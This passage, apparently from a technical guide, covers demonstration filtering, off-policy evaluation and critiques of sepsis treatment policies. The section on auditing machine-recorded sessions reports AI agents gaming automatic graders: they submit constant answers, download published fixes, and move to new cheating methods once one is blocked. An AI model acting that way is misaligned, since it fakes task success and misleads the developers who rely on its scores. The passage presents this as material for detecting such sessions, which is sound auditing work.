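| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | Not reported | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| No filtering | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |

The isolation forest was excellent at finding subtle defects but barely better than guessing at finding the early release. According to Bedi, the two kinds of defect differ because cloning averages out random errors, such as shaking, but keeps shared ones, such as an early release.

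When the defect was a wrong action, only kNN clearly improved on unfiltered data. It gained 12 percentage points, about 45% of the 26.7-point gap between unfiltered and clean data, although Bedi describes the gain as a third of the gap. He concludes that good detection doesn't guarantee a better policy, because trajectory alignment also detected the defect but gained almost nothing. However, trajectory alignment's AUROC was 0.10 lower than kNN's, which makes the comparison less striking.

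A metric with a very low AUROC can tell good demonstrations from bad ones, but it ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the smoothness score would raise its AUROC on the wrong action from 0.24 to 0.76, level with trajectory alignment. Reversing the entropy score would separate the subtle defects almost perfectly, because shaking makes actions vary more. A developer can discover that a score needs reversing only by testing it on demonstrations already known to be good or bad.

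The success rates for subtle defects are much less reliable than the AUROCs. Smoothness detected these defects no better than guessing, but the policy trained on the data it filtered nearly matched the one trained on clean data. The ensemble ranked almost every defective demonstration above the clean ones, yet the policy trained on its filtered data only did as well as the one trained on unfiltered data. Some of these success rates varied by as much as 20 percentage points between seeds, and Bedi treats them as suggestive.

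This single-author study tested one kind of policy on one simulated task, with three seeds. The author chose one kind of defect that would show in the actions and another that would show only in the path, which partly explains why metrics based on actions missed the second. Real archives may have far fewer defects, and a filter's value depends on the defect rate, as it did with the coding tests. If 2% of 1,000 demonstrations are defective, a filter that removes 80% of the defective ones and 10% of the clean ones discards 16 bad demonstrations and 98 good ones.

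### When smoothness is a good guide

Bedi's smoothness filter gave the worst results on the wrong action, but Sojib and colleagues got good results from their related power score. They used recordings of the nut and can tasks by people of mixed skill, including a set from 15 non-experts, and kept the better-scoring half. Average success across eight experiments rose from 58% to 74%, compared with 72% when keeping the half with the best human ratings. Most of the gain came from the non-experts' recordings. In one experiment with the can, success rose from 31% to 86%, while some policies trained on the more skilled recordings hardly changed.

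The researchers also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. They trained a separate policy for each person and gave it 20 attempts. Average success was 15% with all the demonstrations and 38% after removing the worst-scoring 40%. Scoring a simulated dataset took about 10 seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID.

The two studies' results probably differ because their bad demonstrations differ. Novices hesitate, overshoot and try again, which makes their recordings rougher and longer, and they are also likely to make more serious mistakes. Bedi's bad demonstrations came from a script that moved expertly except for an early release, which left their length unchanged. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth but failed demonstration can pass their filter. Their score also omits the gripper, so it can detect an early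 release only if the arm then moves differently.

The power score may work largely because it reflects how long each example lasts. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared components over all frequencies equals the number of readings times the sum of the squared positions. If the gripper is about 50 cm from the origin of its coordinates, a 1 cm tremor raises the total by only about 0.04%, while taking twice as long over the same path quadruples it. The code may make adjustments that the published formula leaves out. The researchers showed that their score beat distance travelled and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), but they didn't compare it with duration.

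An auditor can check whether the score separates good from bad demonstrations by the same person. If it only separates novices from experts, it will miss an expert's mistakes. For example, a bank that ranks loan decisions by how long the officer took might identify trainees but miss an experienced officer who confidently applies the wrong rule.

### Moments where small mistakes matter

Scoring whole demonstrations can hide the few seconds that decide the result. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, instead score each moment by how much a small error there could damage the outcome. They first train a policy by cloning, then train a second program to make it fail by nudging its actions slightly. A model Q learns how likely failure is after each action. The *criticality* of a situation s, where the expert's action is a and the nudge is δ, is:

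C(s) = largest value of Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a), over all permitted nudges δ

If the worst nudge raises the chance of failure from 10% to 70%, the criticality is about 0.6. In one task, criticality peaked while the gripper was lining up with a hammer, before it touched anything. Distance to the object and the size of the movement were poor substitutes for criticality. Policies trained with extra weight on moments selected by those measures did worse on average than ordinary cloning.

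Giving critical moments more weight raised average success on four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%. Success at inserting a peg did not improve (26% before, 25% after), apparently because the original policy was already accurate at the critical moments. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the recorded moments, success was 54% if they chose them by criticality, compared with 47% if they chose at random.

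On a real robot, weighting raised the success rate at stacking cubes from 56% to 76%, and at hanging a roll of tape from 56% to 88%. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the first gain is five extra successes and could be chance.

Criticality measures where an error would matter, but a demonstration can still contain an error at a critical moment. If Bedi's early releases were still in the data, giving that moment more weight could make the policy more likely to drop the object. A developer should therefore remove wrong actions before weighting the data, and could use the scores to choose which seconds of each recording a person should watch. The method also needs real or simulated attempts that include deliberate efforts to cause failure, so it can't be tried on patients. It also can't teach the policy a recovery that nobody demonstrated.

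### Auditing sessions recorded by machines

When an AI agent produced the demonstrations, the usual filter is the score that an automatic grader gave each session. As with coding tests that pass wrong answers, this filter can select the very sessions that exploited a fault in the grader. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe how they looked for such faults while training a language model to work as a team of agents. They checked sessions from 147 training environments every one to three days, with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round. Their purpose was to repair the environments, but a developer can use the same steps on sessions meant for copying:

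1. **Make one record per session.** List every tool result, reward and error, and the reason the session ended.
2. **Check the run-wide invariants.** These are rules that should hold in every session. For example, a session should have only one final result, no result should arrive after it, and every reward should be a finite number.
3. **Count failures.** Calculate the share of sessions in each environment that ended because the software failed.
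4. **Search for signatures of access to grading material.** These include attempts to open the grader's files, downloads from sites that might hold the solution, and feedback that contains parts of the answer.
5. **Look for clusters of identical scores.** Many sessions with exactly the same score often mean that one fixed answer earns it.
6. **Examine the best sessions.** Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the work from the top three sessions in each environment and checked what it actually did.
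7. **Confirm every finding on the raw logs.** A summary record can be wrong, so this comes before removing a session or changing the grader.

In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions got the same score by giving a constant answer, which earned 75% as much as the best honest attempt. In a set of coding tasks, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded a published fix. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average and the rest scored 0.05, so a developer who kept only the highest-scoring sessions would have kept mostly copied answers.

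Software failures can also bias the archive. If a grader gives zero when it times out, a filter will remove correct solutions that are slow to check. Stricter rules can also block honest work, and the team had to correct blocked work or hidden results in 23 environments. Searching for signatures of cheating finds only the methods somebody thought to look for, and blocking one method often led agents to another. Training on a session can pass on a teacher model's hidden traits even if the session shows no sign of cheating.

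### A protocol for testing a filter

Before trusting a filter, an auditor can plant known defects in the archive and measure what the filter does to the policy:

1. **Label the rare cases.** Before calculating any scores, ask people who know the work which unusual cases are valid, and mark them.
2. **Inject known defects.** Damage copies of demonstrations that reviewers have checked. Include shaking and delay, but also smooth recordings with one wrong action at a decisive moment. Try a low rate of defects as well as a high one, and hide the labels from the filter.
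3. **Run the filter.** Calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of defect, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.
4. **Retrain at equal size.** Train policies on the same number of examples from the filtered data, the unfiltered data and the checked clean data. Repeat with several random seeds.
5. **Compare the policies.** Use a simulator or a safe trial, and judge the filter by the results of the policy it produces.
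6. **Check what was lost.** Count the rare cases the filter removed, and test the policies on those cases separately.

Step 5 requires more attempts than many studies make. Each policy needs about 260 attempts, preferably spread over several training runs, to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 36% and 48% success. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when he expanded it to 500 samples.

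The last step matters because a filter can raise average success while making the policy useless in unusual cases. Suppose an archive has 1,000 demonstrations, 50 of them with the object lying on its side. An outlier filter keeps 600, including only five of the 50. A training set of 150 would then contain about one such example, compared with seven or eight without the filter. The results might be:

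| Position of the object | Share of attempts | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| On its side | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| All attempts | 100% | 68.5% | 76.3% |

The overall figure is better with the filter, but the robot now almost always fails when the object is on its side. The auditor should have someone review the 45 rare demonstrations that the filter removed, then put the valid ones back and retrain the policy. A bank that filters its archive for consistency should do the same with loans that broke a rule for a good reason, such as the one to the applicant who was about to pay off her car.

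## Estimating how a new policy would perform before it is used

A robotics team can test a policy by letting the robot attempt the task, but a bank or hospital needs some evidence before a new policy is used to decide anyone's loan or treatment. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records produced by a different policy to estimate the new policy's *value*, the average total reward it would earn per case.

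### Reweighting past decisions

Suppose 1,000 borrowers have missed a payment. For each one, the bank's software randomly chooses between a phone call and a letter, with a 20% chance of a call if the debt is small and an 80% chance if it is large.

| | Phone call | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Small debt | 100 borrowers, 70 paid | 400 borrowers, 240 paid |
| Large debt | 400 borrowers, 160 paid | 100 borrowers, 20 paid |

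The bank wants to know how many people would pay if it phoned everyone. Of the 500 it phoned, 230 (46%) paid. That rate is too low as an estimate for everyone because most of the 500 had large debts, and only 40% of people with large debts paid, compared with 70% of those with small debts. Half of all the people who owe the bank money have small debts, so the estimate for phoning everyone is the average of the two rates, 55%.

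*Importance sampling* gets there by weighting each record. The weight ρ is the probability that the new policy π would take the recorded action, divided by the propensity under the behaviour policy b:

ρ = π(a | x) / b(a | x)

estimate = (sum of ρ × r) / n

Here r is the reward and n is the number of records. The new policy always phones, so a call about a small debt has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, a call about a large debt 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a letter zero. With a reward of 1 for a payment, the estimate is (70 × 5 + 160 × 1.25)/1,000, or 55%.

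This method assumes that the propensities are right, that the archive covers the new policy's actions, and that there are no hidden confounders. Decisions made by the bank's randomising software meet all three conditions, but those made by doctors and loan officers seldom do.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

estimate = (sum of ρ × r) / (sum of ρ)

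This removes some of the effect of chance. If the software had happened to phone only 90 borrowers with small debts, of whom 63 paid, ordinary importance sampling would give 51.5% and the weighted form 54.2%. The weighted form makes the same assumptions, and its estimates usually vary less. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as records accumulate.

### Adding a model of the outcome

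Another approach, the *direct method*, is to train a model q(x, a) to predict the reward for each action, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. It needs no propensities, but it relies on the model predicting well for those actions, including any that are rare in the archive.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct its errors on recorded cases:

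estimate = average of [q(x, π) + ρ × (r − q(x, a))]

The term q(x, π) is the average prediction for the actions the new policy would take. In the bank's case, a model that ignores the size of the debt would predict that 46% of phoned borrowers pay. The weighted errors raise the estimate by 9 percentage points, to 55%. The table shows what happens when the model, the propensities, or both are wrong.

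| Model of payment | Propensity of a call | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses size of debt | Correct | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Ignores size of debt | Correct | 46% | 55% | 55% |
| Uses size of debt | Assumed to be 50% for everyone | 55% | 46% | 55% |
| Ignores size of debt | Assumed to be 50% for everyone | 46% | 46% | 46% |

The doubly robust estimator needs either the outcome model or the propensities to be correct, along with coverage and no hidden confounding. In hospital records, a single problem, such as an unrecorded sign of severity, may make both the model and the propensities wrong.

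The estimator can also give the same answer as importance sampling whatever the reward model. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for debt collection policies, describes one such case. The table's first two rows are another, because the correct propensities exactly match the recorded shares of calls. The two estimates will always agree if an analyst estimates propensities by counting decisions in each group and models the reward from the same groups, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

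### Evaluating a sequence of decisions

For a trajectory, importance sampling multiplies the ratios from every step. *PERRY* (2025), which concerns confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation, writes the weight as:

ρ(trajectory) = product over all steps of π(a | s) / b(a | s)

Suppose a new policy always takes one fixed action in each situation, and that action matches the recorded one 80% of the time at each of 18 steps. If the matches are independent, the policy agrees with the whole trajectory for 0.8¹⁸ of patients, or about 18 in every 1,000. A single disagreement reduces a trajectory's weight to zero, so the other 982 patients contribute nothing to the estimate. If the recorded actions each had a propensity of 0.8, each of the 18 remaining patients counts as about 56 people, and one more death among them raises the estimated death rate by more than 5 percentage points.

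If rewards arrive during a sequence of decisions, an analyst can weight each reward using only the decisions before it, which keeps more of the data. This doesn't help when the only reward is whether a patient leaves hospital alive.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids multiplying weights by extending the direct method to trajectories. It trains a model Q to predict the total reward from taking an action now and following the new policy afterwards. In each round, the analyst fits a new model to targets that the previous one helped calculate:

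new Q = the function f that minimises the average of [r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)) − f(s, a)]²

Q starts at zero. After the first round it predicts the immediate reward, after the second it also includes the reward one step later, and so on. At s′, this method uses the action that the policy under evaluation would choose, unlike the learning methods that use the best available action. The final estimate is the average of Q over patients' starting situations.

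Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) assumes that the recorded situation contains everything needed to predict what follows, that the model can represent the true values, that the data cover the actions the new policy would take, and that no unrecorded factor influenced both the past decisions and their outcomes. Small errors can accumulate because each round of fitting uses the previous round's predictions. An error of 1 percentage point at each of 18 steps could add up to 18 points.

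### Effective sample size

An estimate based on thousands of records may depend on very few of them. *Effective sample size* measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose the trajectories of 99 patients each have a weight of 0.5 and that of a hundredth patient has a weight of 50. The weights add up to 99.5 and their squares to 2,524.75, so the effective sample size is 99.5²/2,524.75, or about 3.9. The hundredth patient's trajectory has about half of the total weight. With ten deaths among the other 99 patients, the weighted death rate is about 5% if the hundredth patient lived and 55% if that patient died.

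Even moderate differences between policies can greatly reduce the effective sample size over enough steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* includes a simulation of a family support programme, with trajectories of 4 to 64 steps, where researchers can calculate the right answer exactly. In one situation, the behaviour policy sends a visitor 40% of the time and the new policy 10% of the time. The average squared weight is then 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.6 × 1.5², or 1.375. If every step had this average, 500 trajectories would give an effective sample size of about 140 after four steps and three after 16.

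Capping large weights raises the effective sample size without adding evidence. In the example with 100 trajectories, a cap of 10 would raise it from 3.9 to 28, but the estimate would no longer describe the policy the auditor asked about. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) includes an analysis with uncapped weights alongside the capped one, so readers can see how much the cap matters.

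The effective sample size can be high even when coverage is poor. If the new policy would often take actions that are missing from the records, the weights on the recorded decisions may be nearly equal but too small on average. With good coverage and correct propensities, the average weight should be close to 1. An average of 0.3 suggests that the records cover only about 30% of what the new policy would do.

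### OVISS, a policy for starting vasopressin

Doctors treat the dangerously low blood pressure of septic shock with norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 μg/kg/min, but *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (2026) notes that this threshold comes from expert practice rather than randomised trials. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used offline reinforcement learning to look for a better rule.

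They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They divided each patient's first 120 hours of shock into one-hour steps, and at each step the policy could start vasopressin or wait. They then evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients in three external datasets from 227 hospitals. In the external data, the policy differed greatly from what clinicians had done:

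| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 μg/kg/min | 0.20 μg/kg/min |
| Median organ failure score (SOFA) at the start | 9 | 7 |

Weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's reward to be 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), on a scale the researchers devised. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), an appraisal for intensive care doctors, reports that the reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each hour survived, with further points for improvements such as a lower organ failure score. The 31 points can't be converted into lives saved because, as the appraisal points out, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours would get the same survival score as one who dies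 after 44 hours.

In the 628 patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the policy would help or harm patients at the hospitals whose data were used to develop it.

A second analysis compared hours when clinicians acted as the policy advised with hours when they didn't. After adjustment for recorded facts, the odds of death in hospital were lower when clinicians followed the advice (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a kidney machine were also lower (0.47), while the odds of needing a ventilator were the same (1.00). Three simple rules, including one to start vasopressin when blood lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, did worse than the clinicians. These odds ratios describe an association with following the advice, and adopting the policy for everyone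 could have a different effect.

The policy's recommendations rarely matched clinicians' decisions over a patient's whole course. Clinicians gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the policy also recommended it, but only 338 (14%) got it in the recommended hour. If these patients all come from the external data, about 509 others neither received vasopressin nor had it recommended. That would make roughly 850 complete matches, or 8% of the 10,217 patients. The main article gives no effective sample size, so a reader can't tell how many patients dominate the estimate. The Bottom Line adds that the researchers didn't report how many weights they capped in the second analysis or how accurately their model predicted clinicians' decisions.

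Kalimouttou and colleagues did more than most to test for hidden confounding. They reported an E-value of 1.46, so an unmeasured factor with fairly modest links to both treatment and death could explain the result. The same calculation gives about 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. The records omitted the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, and either might have links of that strength to both treatment and death.

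Adding information about the hospital and intensive care unit changed the odds ratio in one dataset to 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01. The researchers call this consistent with the main result, but the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect.

They also ran two tests in which they expected to find nothing. First, they checked whether following the policy was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. They found no clear link (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44), but this test could hardly have detected hidden severity, since sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered hours. Second, they tested an arbitrary rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock and found no clear link with death either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30).

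Some reasonable changes to the analysis weakened the findings. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio for death was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The results were also not statistically significant with two-hour time steps, or when each part of the reward had equal weight.

The estimated benefit is large compared with what trials have found. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites randomised evidence that drugs of this type reduce the risk of death by about 5%, with an interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. It advises caution about OVISS but notes that choosing the right patients and starting earlier might help more than those trials suggest.

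No randomised trial appears to have tested the OVISS policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the closest trial, VASSPR, which randomises hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 μg/kg/min. That could show whether starting earlier helps on average, but not whether the OVISS policy chooses the right patients and times. OVISS is a good reason to run a trial, but its findings are too uncertain to justify giving 87% of patients a drug that 31% now receive.

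### What a narrow interval leaves out

A confidence interval usually describes how much an estimate would vary from one sample of patients to another. It doesn't account for errors in the model, the reward or the records. Weighing someone 100 times on a scale that reads 5 kg too high gives a narrow interval around the wrong weight.

An August 2026 study of glucocorticoids, steroid drugs given to some sepsis patients, shows how easily this can mislead. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used conservative Q-learning on data from 3,070 MIMIC-IV patients to train a policy that chose a daily dose for up to seven days. FQE estimated the policy's value at 1.94 (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 1.96), compared with 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) for clinicians. In a second dataset, the values were 1.82 and 1.71,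 and again the intervals didn't overlap.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the reward, which was 1 for a patient who survived and −1 for one who died. Since 38.6% of the patients died, the average final reward under the clinicians was about 0.23 (0.614 − 0.386). The researchers also evaluated a version with small daily bonuses for better organ function and blood sugar, worth at most 0.15 a day. If every patient had earned the full bonus on all seven days, the clinicians' average would have been only 1.28.

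Counting only deaths within the seven days would raise the final reward, but never above 1. The bonuses are also far smaller in practice. A patient who starts with the median organ failure score of 6 and recovers completely gains only about 0.15 from that part of the reward over the whole stay. The researchers may have rescaled the rewards, or FQE may have overestimated them. The main article doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the narrow intervals don't reflect it.

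The choice of patients may also have biased the estimates. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone with no record of receiving glucocorticoids, even though their policy gave the drugs less often than clinicians did. They also excluded patients with fewer than three days of observations, which removed many early deaths and quick recoveries. Grouping records into 24-hour intervals may also have inflated the forecasts, as similar grouping did in Frost and colleagues' diabetes simulator.

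The study found that patients with higher predicted returns survived more often. This suggests that its model could distinguish healthier patients from sicker ones, but it doesn't show that changing their treatment would help.

An auditor can catch some of these problems by estimating the value of the clinicians' own policy and comparing the estimate with the average reward in the file. This is a useful test of FQE, because the model could get that value wrong. It is much less useful for importance sampling, because when the auditor treats the clinicians' policy as both the old and the new policy, every weight is 1 and the estimate equals the recorded average.

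### Choosing an estimator

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, where running each policy showed its true value. No estimator was clearly best. The most reliable was MAGIC, which combines fitted Q evaluation (FQE) with importance weights and sets how much of each trajectory the model estimates. Its error was within 10% of the best method's in 30.0% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for FQE alone.

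Adding weights to a model helped when the records left out important information about the situation, but it could hurt when researchers had little data and had to estimate the behaviour policy. In a long Atari racing game, no direct method was clearly better than using the average reward in the archive as the estimate.

Voloshin and colleagues also found that differences between the old and new policies reduced accuracy more than long trajectories, which had been believed to be the main difficulty. Lengthening trajectories made estimates about ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the policy difference made them about 100 times less accurate. An auditor therefore has reason to worry even about short trajectories if the new policy departs sharply from past practice.

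Justin Fu and colleagues published another benchmark, DOPE, in 2021. It focuses on robot control and also measures how well estimators rank policies. An estimator that overestimates every policy's value by 20% can still identify the best policy. These benchmarks are useful for comparing methods, but simulated robots and games can't show how accurate an estimator is when doctors acted for reasons they didn't record.

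Recent clinical studies often report several estimators together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses FQE, weighted importance sampling, a weighted doubly robust estimator and a learned simulator of patients. Disagreement between their estimates is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all four use the same records and can share errors.

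An estimate from a learned simulator is especially weak evidence if the developer also used the simulator to train the policy. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) reviews work on pumps that support a failing heart. In one of the studies it covers, researchers used data from 379 patients to train a policy for reducing pump support. They tested the simulator's forecasts on held-out patients, but estimated the policy's value inside the simulator. A simulator that forecasts well under past treatment can still be wrong about treatments doctors seldom tried.

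### Lower bounds on improvement

A developer who wants to avoid making things worse can ask for a *high-confidence lower bound*, a figure that the new policy's value should exceed with, say, 95% confidence. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed tests of this kind in 2015. The usual procedure is:

1. split the archive into two parts;
2. use one part to train and choose a single policy;
3. use the other part to calculate a lower bound on that policy's value;
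4. keep the current policy unless the bound is above its value.

One way to calculate a bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data:

lower bound = estimate − B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible weighted reward, and δ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose survival counts as a reward of 1, and 15 of the 18 patients survived in the example where the policy matches 18 of 1,000 trajectories, each with a weight of about 56. Importance sampling then estimates 83% survival. At a δ of 5%, the formula subtracts about 215 percentage points, which puts the lower bound below zero and makes it useless. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1.8 million trajectories.

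A bound based on the normal distribution would be about 48%, which is more informative but unreliable when only 18 records have any weight. Another option is *bootstrapping*, in which the analyst draws thousands of new samples from the archive, with replacement, and counts how often the new policy beats the old one. But resampling 18 patients adds no information about what would have happened to patients unlike them.

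In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a bootstrap test to compare clinicians' decisions with a policy for giving drugs that remove excess fluid. They trained the policy on hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on 6,805 stays from 2019. Estimated mortality was 5.70% under the policy, compared with 6.22% under the clinicians, and the policy did better than the clinicians in 96.7% of 1,000 resamples.

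The estimated reduction passes a one-sided test at the 5% level (P = 0.03), but its two-sided 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points and so includes zero. The results don't conflict, because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error in each direction. Developers should choose the test before they see the results.

Developers should use the held-back data only once. If a developer tests 20 policies that are no better than current practice, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is about 64%. A lower bound on a policy's performance is valid only if its estimator's assumptions hold, so a hidden confounder can make a harmful policy look like an improvement with high confidence.

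### What a report must state

Lee and colleagues' study is a good example of how to report results. Their policy grouped patients' conditions into 60 types. It left the decision to clinicians in 36 and recommended the clinicians' usual choice in 22. In the other two, it always recommended the drug, which clinicians gave only about a third of the time.

Because the policy stayed close to current practice, its effective sample size was 3,168 of 6,805 stays. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two unusual conditions, the effective sample size was 550, and estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. This group accounts for almost all of the overall gain (1.58 × 2,152/6,805 = 0.50 of the 0.52 percentage points). An auditor can therefore focus on this group when looking for a hidden confounder, such as a reason why doctors gave the drug to some of these patients and not others.

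A report on any policy should include:

- **Effective sample size.** Give it for the whole test set and for the cases where the policy departs from current practice, along with the largest weight, the average weight and any cap.
- **Coverage.** State how often the archive contains the recommended action in similar cases, and how many whole trajectories match.
- **Simple baselines.** Evaluate current practice, always treating, never treating and a one-line rule in the same way. If an obviously dangerous rule also scores well, the estimator or the data is probably at fault.
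- **Sensitivity to data splits.** Repeat the training and evaluation with different divisions of the data, and report the worst result as well as the average. When Lee and colleagues used a single split and a single way of grouping patients, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.46%, higher than the clinicians' 6.22%.
- **Other choices.** Show how the result changes with the estimator, reward, discount factor and length of each step.

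The report should also say when the evidence is too weak for an estimate. Lee and colleagues rejected any policy whose effective sample size was below 10% of the validation data. When they removed the feature that left some decisions to clinicians, no policy passed, and they reported "no viable policy" instead of a number. The 10% cutoff is a judgement. A minimum count is also useful, because 10% of 200 patients is much less evidence than 10% of 20,000.

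Past data may be enough to evaluate a policy for some people but not for others. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes finding the difficult cases by training several versions of a reward model and comparing their predictions. If five versions put one group's chance of repaying a loan at between 59% and 61%, the lender's records probably contain enough similar cases. If the estimates for another group range from 20% to 90%, the records probably don't contain enough, and more would help. If all the versions predict that outcomes vary widely within a group, the lender needs more informative facts about each applicant. Similar estimates can still be wrong if every version misses the same hidden confounder.

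For the lender, this could mean giving no estimate for the kinds of applicants its officers always refused. If it gave a single figure for all applicants, readers could not tell that part of it was a guess.

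## Criticising a published dataset and policy: two cases

Researchers who doubt a published result can check it if they can get the records and the code. Outsiders did this with a policy for treating sepsis and with a dataset about people awaiting trial. Their criticism of the policy was partly right. They found a serious error in the dataset, but it did not change the best-known finding from that data.

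### How to carry out a critique

1. **Obtain the data and code.** Ask in writing, and note the date and the version received. Code often settles questions that a paper's methods section leaves open.
2. **Rebuild the set of cases.** Start from the raw records, apply the published rules, and count the cases after each one. Explain any difference from the published total before going on.
3. **Recount the main figures.** Repeat the count by month and by group, because a mistake in preparing the data often produces a sudden jump.
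4. **Run an absurd policy as a baseline.** Score a policy that no practitioner would accept, such as treating nobody, in the same way as the new one. If it beats current practice, find out why before believing any of the scores.
5. **Inspect extreme recommendations with a practitioner.** Choose cases by a fixed rule, such as the largest gap between the policy's advice and normal practice. Then check whether any fault they reveal is common.
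6. **State what would change the verdict.** Name the result that would answer each criticism, so that the authors know what to produce.
7. **Invite a reply.** Send the authors the draft and the code, correct any errors they find, and link to their answer.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy for giving intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained and first tested it on 17,083 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Massachusetts database described above. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and recorded 48 facts at each step.

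A clustering program grouped steps with similar readings into 750 *states*. As in Spear and colleagues' sepsis data, five levels of each treatment gave 25 possible actions. A stay earned a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The researchers then counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. From these counts, they used policy iteration, a standard method, to find the action with the highest expected reward in each state. They built 500 versions of the model, scored them on held-back patients with weighted importance sampling, and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound.

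They tested this policy on 79,073 stays from other American hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On average, it recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

A value of 84.5 implies that (100 − 84.5)/200 = 7.75% of patients would have died, or fewer once discounting is taken into account. Of these patients, 16.4% actually died in hospital. Halving deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary, and the paper notes that attempts to find new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, so the estimate needs checking.

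### The policy of giving no drugs

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) starts with a figure from the original paper that compares the doctors and the new policy with a policy of giving no one fluids or vasopressors. In most of the 500 models, the policy of giving neither scored higher than the doctors.

About a month later, the original researchers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explained that, to score the no-drug policy, the estimator discards every patient who received a drug. That score therefore comes from the healthiest patients, while the doctors' score comes from all patients.

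This explanation is probably right, but it also means the estimator has a weakness. Importance weights should correct for such differences, but they can't if a severe state has no untreated patients, or if the untreated ones are healthier in ways the 48 facts don't capture. In the earlier hospital example, hidden severity made treating nobody look best.

The same estimator produced the new policy's score. To keep every patient in the calculation, the researchers assumed that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and split the other 1% evenly among the remaining 24 actions. If a doctor was equally likely to choose the recommended action or another one, choosing the other would make the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller (0.99 ÷ (0.01/24)). In practice, the score depends on patients whose doctors happened to choose the action the policy recommended almost every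 time.

Komorowski and colleagues argued that the new policy could not have the same bias. They wrote that if the estimator favoured untreated patients, the policy would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. But policy iteration chose the actions using the transition counts. The estimator only scored the 500 finished policies and helped to choose among them, so the chosen policy's recommendations are weak evidence of whether its score is accurate.

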